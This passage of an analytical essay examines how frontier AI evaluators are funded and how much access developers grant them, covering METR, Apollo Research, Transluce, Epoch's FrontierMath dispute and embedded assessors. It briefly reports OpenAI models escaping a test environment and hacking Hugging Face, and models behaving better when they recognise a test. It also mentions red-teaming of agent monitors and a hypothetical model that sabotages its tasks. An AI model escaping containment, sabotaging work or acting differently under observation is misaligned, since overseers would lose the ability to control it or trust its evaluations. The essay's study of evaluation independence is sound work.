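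Of the evaluators who replied, 42% said a client or another important party had at some point pressured them to misrepresent their findings, and 70% of this group had faced such pressure more than once. Usually the other party wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40% of incidents, the evaluator believed the person knew they were asking for a misrepresentation. In the other incidents, the person may have sincerely thought the evaluator was being unfair.

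Most evaluators seem to have resisted the pressure. They said it had led to misrepresentation in 16% of incidents, although people may not like to admit this even in an anonymous survey. Evaluators who had had a bad experience may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the 42% too high. The problem also occurs outside the United States. Social Science Space (2016) describes an international comparison in which 49% of German and 90% of Swiss evaluators who had faced pressure had faced it more than once.

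Some requests for changes are reasonable. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) points out that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else. An INGO improves a report by asking the evaluator to correct the number of wells, but asking the evaluator to leave out the wells that have run dry is asking for a misrepresentation.

A survey like this also misses evaluators who hope for another contract and soften a report before anyone asks, since they can usually guess which passages the client won't like.

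### When a paid auditor is more trustworthy

Payment by the audited party does the most damage when that party also chooses the auditor. Gujarat's factories could look for a lenient auditor and rehire it the next year. In American public companies, a committee of directors normally chooses the auditor, so managers don't choose who checks their accounts. The directors have their own interests, but they may be less keen than managers to hide a manager's mistake. Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful where learning a client's books takes months, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

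An auditor also has more reason to be accurate when someone else can repeat the work. In Gujarat, the colleges could do this with the same equipment, at the same outlet, a few days later. An evaluator's interviews are much harder to re-check, because villagers may give a different interviewer different answers. Where nobody repeats the work, the public can discover mistakes only through their consequences. An unexpected bankruptcy quickly exposes a mistake in a financial audit, but dirty water can flow for years without anyone tracing it to a particular factory.

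AI evaluators start from a weak position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier developers largely decide who tests their models, who pays and which results the public sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties. The standard terms would reduce what an evaluator loses by being strict. Disclosure would affect reports less, because it helps readers decide how far to trust a report but gives the evaluator little reason to change it.

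Mistakes in AI evaluation may also go unnoticed for a long time. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the error may not be discovered until someone tries to use the model to make one.

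## Who pays the organisations that test frontier AI models?

Frontier developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves. A 2026 paper, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, covers 75 public system cards and traces every evaluation they cite to an evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outside evaluators, or roughly two per system card.

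The same few outside organisations appear in the system cards of several developers, and some of them take money from the developers whose models they help to test. Most of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

A count like this gives a quick automated test the same weight as weeks of expert work, so it can't show how much outsiders influenced a release. It also omits anything evaluators and funders don't disclose, including secret payments.

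Some outside evaluators charge the developers whose models they test, but one of the best known refuses developers' money. Others rely mostly on donations, and governments run their own evaluators.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

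METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, a rule it repeats in its fundraising appeal, *Why donate?*. Without that rule, a developer's executives could personally donate money that METR would not accept from the company. METR argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy and lets it choose the research it thinks most promising.

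So far METR has found plenty of donors. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million from a single funding initiative. By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. This funding lets METR examine a handful of companies much more closely than Charity Navigator can examine its 240,000 charities.

Developers give METR a large supply of free tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They normally charge for these. METR could probably afford to buy tokens for models already on sale, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, so it still needs developers' cooperation even though it refuses their money.

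METR does publish findings that a developer might not like. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar work at OpenAI. This is some evidence of independence, but developers often want to hear about weaknesses they can fix. A report that a model is too dangerous to release would be stronger evidence.

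Even if a non-profit turns down a developer's money, its staff can still have something to gain from the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a staff member's ties would trust the assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of someone who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic while talking to Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator was also working for the developer. The answer was correct but did not address the conflict of interest, since a job offer may matter far more to an evaluator than a fee does to the evaluator's employer. To its credit, METR disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman's account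 of them relies on those disclosures.

Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, sets different limits on the funding it accepts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the developers themselves. Its policy allows paid evaluations, but it had not carried out any as of early November 2026.

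These donors may well support Transluce because they worry about what their employers are building. But many of them presumably own shares in those employers, so a damaging report could reduce both their wealth and their donations. Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 38% would leave out someone who had resigned a month before donating. METR's rule avoids the problem but must cost it some donations, since employees of frontier developers are often well paid and some care a great deal about this work.

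### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models among others, takes nearly the opposite view from METR. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries, in which people are paid for their work. It presents this as a current arrangement and accepts that other ways of paying may become promising later.

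Apollo never accepts a fee that depends on the outcome of an evaluation. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it.

The rule on separate grants is probably the most useful of these. Without it, a developer could reward a lenient evaluator with a $2 million research grant that is not in the evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen's non-audit work for Enron raised a similar concern.

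OpenAI makes a similar promise as a developer that pays evaluators. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline. It says payment can be in money, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both, and never depends on the results. OpenAI gives much the same reason as Apollo, that evaluation needs enough money to last. But it doesn't list which assessors accepted payment or how much they received, so readers have to check each evaluator's own policy.

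A fee that doesn't depend on the result is better than one that does, but it protects only the evaluator's income from the current test. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 to test a model, and the developer releases two such models a year. The developer has to pay for this test even if it dislikes the report, but if it then hires someone else, the evaluator loses $600,000 a year. Gujarat's auditors were under the same kind of pressure to keep their clients.

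Some tests cost so much that the developer has to pay for them, even when outsiders check the results. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills for experiments on that scale. OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise its methods. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and gave its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. The reviewers could find mistakes in the experiments but could not repeat the experiments themselves.

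### Companies that work inside a developer

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The first it named was Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose staff will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of work.

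Anthropic will fund the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from governments or from a fund that all developers contribute to and a separate body uses to pay evaluators, but that neither source exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, also points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

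A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. One requirement is independence, which for Anthropic rules out holding shares in the developer or depending on it financially. The update named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

Accenture as a whole appears to meet that requirement, but Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work for Anthropic, may not. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, it would bring in $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm that size has far too much to lose to cheat for one client. But Andersen was large too, and its Houston office still depended heavily on Enron. Faculty may come to depend on Anthropic in a similar way.

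Accenture's other business with Anthropic could influence it in either direction. Accenture relies on Claude Code, so it has good reason to find out whether Anthropic's models are safe. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report might frighten those customers.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman notes. If Anthropic still owns its stake, one of OpenAI's main rivals part-owns a company that assesses it. This possible conflict of interest might tempt Goodfire to be too harsh, whereas the usual worry about paid evaluators is that they will be too lenient. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor often has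 none.

### Evaluators that taxpayers fund

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs a developer's fee to stay open. They also have knowledge that private evaluators can't easily buy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker might behave.

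Public and private money are not clearly separate. When the two governments' institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, they used several sets of test questions and tasks that Open Philanthropy, a private foundation now called Coefficient Giving, says it helped to fund. Some of the tasks came from METR, and the British institute is one of METR's donors.

Governments also have their own interests. A ministry that wants its country's AI companies to grow may be reluctant to publish bad news about them. A new government can also cut an institute's budget however good its tests are, much as the American government cut aid programmes in 2025.

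### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can also pay for a test that other people use. Anthropic announced such a programme in 2024, offering to pay outsiders to create benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models (Digital Trends, *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*). An evaluator that never takes a fee may still use a test that a developer commissioned.

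The best-known dispute over such an arrangement concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, commissioned original problems from dozens of mathematicians and introduced the benchmark in November 2024, when the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

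Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. A developer with the answers could train a model on them, and the model might then score highly by memorising the solutions rather than working them out. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, but outsiders could not check whether it had kept to the agreement.

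In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could test models on those problems.

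The episode doesn't show that OpenAI cheated or that its money biased Epoch. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two results are hard to compare, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Still, an organisation anxious to please OpenAI would probably have hesitated to publish the lower score.

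OpenAI's access to the answers and the secrecy did more damage than the payment. For six weeks before the 25% score appeared in December, readers had been told that the benchmark came from an independent non-profit, so they had no reason to ask who owned the questions.

Epoch still works with developers but now discloses much more about that work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch promises to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It also seeks work that gives it full control over what it publishes. The list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

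### Ranking sites that sell to the developers they rank

Many people learn about AI models from public rankings, which mostly compare how useful the models are rather than how safe. Some of the organisations that produce these rankings do business with the developers whose models they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranks on its own leaderboard, SEAL.

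Scale AI keeps its questions private because developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on any benchmark published online. Even Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, has this problem, because developers have used its conversations as training data. A private test is harder to game, but outsiders can't inspect it, so they have to trust a company that earns money from some of the developers it ranks. This conflict of interest became more direct in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI.

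A ranking company might favour its customers' models without meaning to. Suppose its experts write sample answers, and a developer trains a model to imitate those answers. If the same experts later judge that model, they may prefer it simply because it writes the way they do.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* tests this idea with AI models in place of human experts. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one new model on each set of answers and asked both new models 805 further questions. GPT-4o and Claude then judged which answers were better.

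| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o judged the two models about equally good, while Claude clearly favoured the one trained on Claude's own answers. Claude's verdicts put that model 81 points ahead on the kind of rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses. By comparison, developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

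The experiment can't show which judge was right. Claude may have been biased towards its own imitator, or the imitator may have been better and GPT-4o biased against it. Human experts may also judge differently from these models. But the result suggests that a ranking can depend heavily on who wrote the training data, even if nobody is trying to help a customer. The researchers want private evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with developers. This would alert readers to the problem, but using different experts for training and for judging would do more to solve it.

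### Fees or donations?

The table compares the arrangements of some of these evaluators.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other sources and ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Donations; free tokens from developers |
| Transluce | None from the companies so far | 38% of 2025 revenue from developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Asks for a market-rate fee | Refuses other grants and investments from those clients |
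| Epoch AI | Payment for some projects | Mostly donations |
| Accenture | Direct funding from Anthropic | Large user of Anthropic's products |
| Government institutes | No need for fees | Taxes |

The best argument for fees is that income from them would grow with the need for evaluation as developers release more models. Donors may lose interest or find another cause. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR raised $71 million, but a new evaluator without its reputation would probably struggle to raise a fraction of that.

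Fees are arguably fairer too. When METR reviews a developer's work for free, its donors pay for something that also benefits a very rich company. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that charges them fees cannot have the safety of hundreds of clients, as a large accounting firm does. With five clients paying equal fees, it would get 20% of its income from each, a far larger share than Andersen got from Enron. It could take on other work, as Accenture does, but its new customers and business partners may have their own stake in the results of its evaluations.

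Donations remove the most obvious reason for an evaluator to be lenient, which is that the developer could stop paying it. They can also leave the evaluator very dependent on one donor. Epoch's published list includes about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, and roughly $48 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. A single gift in October 2026 accounted for nearly half the total. These figures leave out smaller donations and Epoch's paid work, but Epoch would have to shrink if Coefficient Giving stopped donating.

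Depending on a foundation is usually less worrying than depending on a developer, because the foundation's products are not being tested, but it still carries risks. Fieldworkers in Ghana told their funders what they thought the funders wanted to hear, and evaluators could do the same. A donor who gives money because AI seems dangerous may find an alarming report more interesting than a reassuring one, while a donor with money in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman says some have, may prefer the reassuring one. Epoch itself invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Transluce holds no shares in developers, though it takes a lot of money from their employees.

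## What else can an AI developer control besides the fee?

Even METR, which refuses developers' money, needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records of how the company trained and monitored it. Similarly, an INGO that needed no donors would still need visas from the country where it worked.

A developer decides whether to invite an evaluator, which models and records to show it, and how long to give it. The developer usually has some say in what the evaluator publishes and later decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

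### Who gets in, what they see and for how long

In Gujarat, the researchers took the choice of auditor away from the factories. AI developers still choose their evaluators, and sometimes they also vet the individual team members. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI had to approve each person Transluce would send to its offices in December 2026. OpenAI can reasonably screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a developer could use the same power to keep out an investigator who had embarrassed it before, and outsiders would struggle to tell why that person was rejected.

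Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors all use of the model by its own staff.

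Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Gujarat's factories might have done the same if the colleges had announced their visits. An evaluator who can read records of the model's ordinary work has some protection against this. Apollo charges developers for evaluations, so it may gain from selling them a longer and deeper service, but readers can judge its argument without trusting its motives.

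Developers also control how long evaluators have to test a model before its release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR was concerned about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR expected that the models could do better on its benchmarks if it put more effort into drawing out their abilities. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

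A short deadline matters most when the evaluator is looking for something rare. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing sabotage at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An evaluator with time for 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it, while one with time for 3,000 has a 95% chance. A developer in a hurry to release a model could therefore get a cleaner report without pressuring anyone.

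### Permission to publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had approved reports by METR and Apollo, among others. But the published clauses don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

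The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, the work the tester produced and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester that thought OpenAI had shown it too little might have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers so.

METR negotiated better terms for a pilot it ran in February and March 2026. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without the companies' knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In May, METR published a report on all four companies that used these facts.

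The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but told them the draft was a notice, not a request for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the companies kept a lot of control in other ways.

A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. It could apparently have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn. If five companies joined such an exercise and the one with the weakest safeguards left, the other four would make the industry look safer than it is.

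The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR called this judgement subjective, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the text.

METR hoped to run a similar exercise in late 2026 and would need companies to agree to it. It says its work relies on strong working relationships with them and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

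METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful evaluator would drop a claim it couldn't defend. The lack of comparisons between the four companies is a bigger loss than any dropped claim, because a minister or a customer may want to know which company is the least careful. The fieldworkers in Ghana softened their reports because they feared losing funding. METR seems to have felt a milder pressure of the same kind over access, but unlike the fieldworkers, it told its readers about it.

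### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in the autumn of 2026 and let embedded evaluators into their offices. In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms, which give six METR researchers Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

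Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

By then, METR had begun separate work at Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to late October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the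 evidence METR found most informative.

The redaction terms for that work were looser than the ones Anthropic announced in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same assessment, notes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

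The assessment also showed that an insider can learn things a reader of public documents can't. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly have passed it. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate, as was Oxfam GB's statement to DFID that the misconduct in Haiti did not involve fraud, but each organisation knew something that would have changed how people read its statement.

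Developers have reasons for keeping some of this information private. Anthropic argues that publishing everything relevant to its safety work could help malicious people, and that some of it, such as information about the company's computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

In late November, the chair of the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

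The point about other developers has merit. If METR had published a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace, rivals might have copied its methods, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been asking the industry to slow down. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge which reason applies to each. A parliamentary committee could perhaps have read them in private, but White's letter does not offer that.

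### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The four have different jobs. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says METR would set its own priorities within that run (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

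Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A takeover offer could influence an assessor's owners far more than a fee, although turning one down is a sign of independence.

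The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with two of the OpenAI arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What the developer can remove | Material in narrow, agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
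| What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits | Whether it thinks each redaction was justified | How redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The least favourable term of its agreement with OpenAI bans it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes there. The committee, which OpenAI describes as independent, belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

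Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish something an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which OpenAI calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody was watching the monitoring system one weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and that this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule would keep mistaken gossip out of a report. But a similar rule could also have helped Oxfam GB's managers keep damaging findings out of a report in 2011, when much of the evidence came from what employees told investigators.

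A developer can also control an evaluator's access to employees and internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee would probably hesitate to bring Apollo a complaint about a manager under this rule. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

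OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Anthropic had likewise said in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under that autumn's White House accord but falls well short of what Altman promised. He still welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

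OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of the principles for outside assessment. A delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use. It is harder to see why OpenAI would need one if an assessor discovered that staff had skipped a safety test.

Despite these limits, the terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contracts. Apollo now has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly what it was unable to examine, and it treats them as an essential part of the agreement. These disclosures let readers see how much to discount the report, although they don't reveal what OpenAI has withheld.

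### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to help it. About six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to independently audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

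OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

The former employees published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied foul play in their communication with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had instead accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruitment work and had later asked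 IT to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI denied this the next day. In AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. It also praised their work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

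Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. An employer may have to dismiss someone who shares information without authorisation, even with an evaluator it invited, and may have good reasons not to discuss the details. Only Korbak's account, which OpenAI has not confirmed, links any of the dismissals directly to METR.

The letter expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors it named in November. The rules on talking to employees are fairly strict, but nobody has shown that they result from the dismissals.

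An engineer who hears that METR's main contact lost his job, and that he blames his conversations with METR, may have reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator, whether or not the contact is right. Clear written rules about what employees may share would help, and because of OpenAI's approved list, at least some employees know they are safe to talk.

### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, naming METR as an example and comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A few days later, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

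Gyges's most serious objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.

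Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence, because it accepts free tokens and has indirect links to Anthropic through donors. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

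The last objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor, who works for the government and can start proceedings that end in prison.

The closest thing to a reply from inside METR is *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published nine days after the essay. Cotra works at METR but speaks only for herself, and she does not mention Gyges. She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". A bank supervisor can check a bank's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

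Cotra and Gyges agree more than their tone suggests. Neither thinks METR can now do for AI what a supervisor does for a bank. Cotra's proposal would give readers less need to trust METR's staff or worry about their friendships. METR's November report on Anthropic fell far short of that proposal because most of the best evidence was missing.

However, the same report is evidence against Gyges's concern about personal ties. If those ties had made METR unable to criticise Anthropic, METR would probably not have announced that Anthropic had redacted so much or questioned the wording of Anthropic's public estimate. In its accompanying review, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

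These criticisms don't seem to have harmed Anthropic much. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with the report on its research, and cited the accelerating pace of AI to explain why Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. METR has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to delay a valuable product, which would be a much harder test of the relationship.

Gyges's point about size also holds up fairly well. Two and a half people can study one question closely for eleven weeks, and six can do more, but neither group can watch everything that thousands of employees do.

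Gyges calls the objection about power the least important, yet it is the hardest to answer. Even if METR became much larger, moved out of its shared offices and paid for its own tokens, Anthropic could still end its access. METR's best protection would be to tell the public, since a company that had promised to let evaluators in would have to explain why it had ended one's access. But the terms of METR's spring pilot let companies leave without that embarrassment.

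## Can funders, the public or professional standards hold AI evaluators to account?

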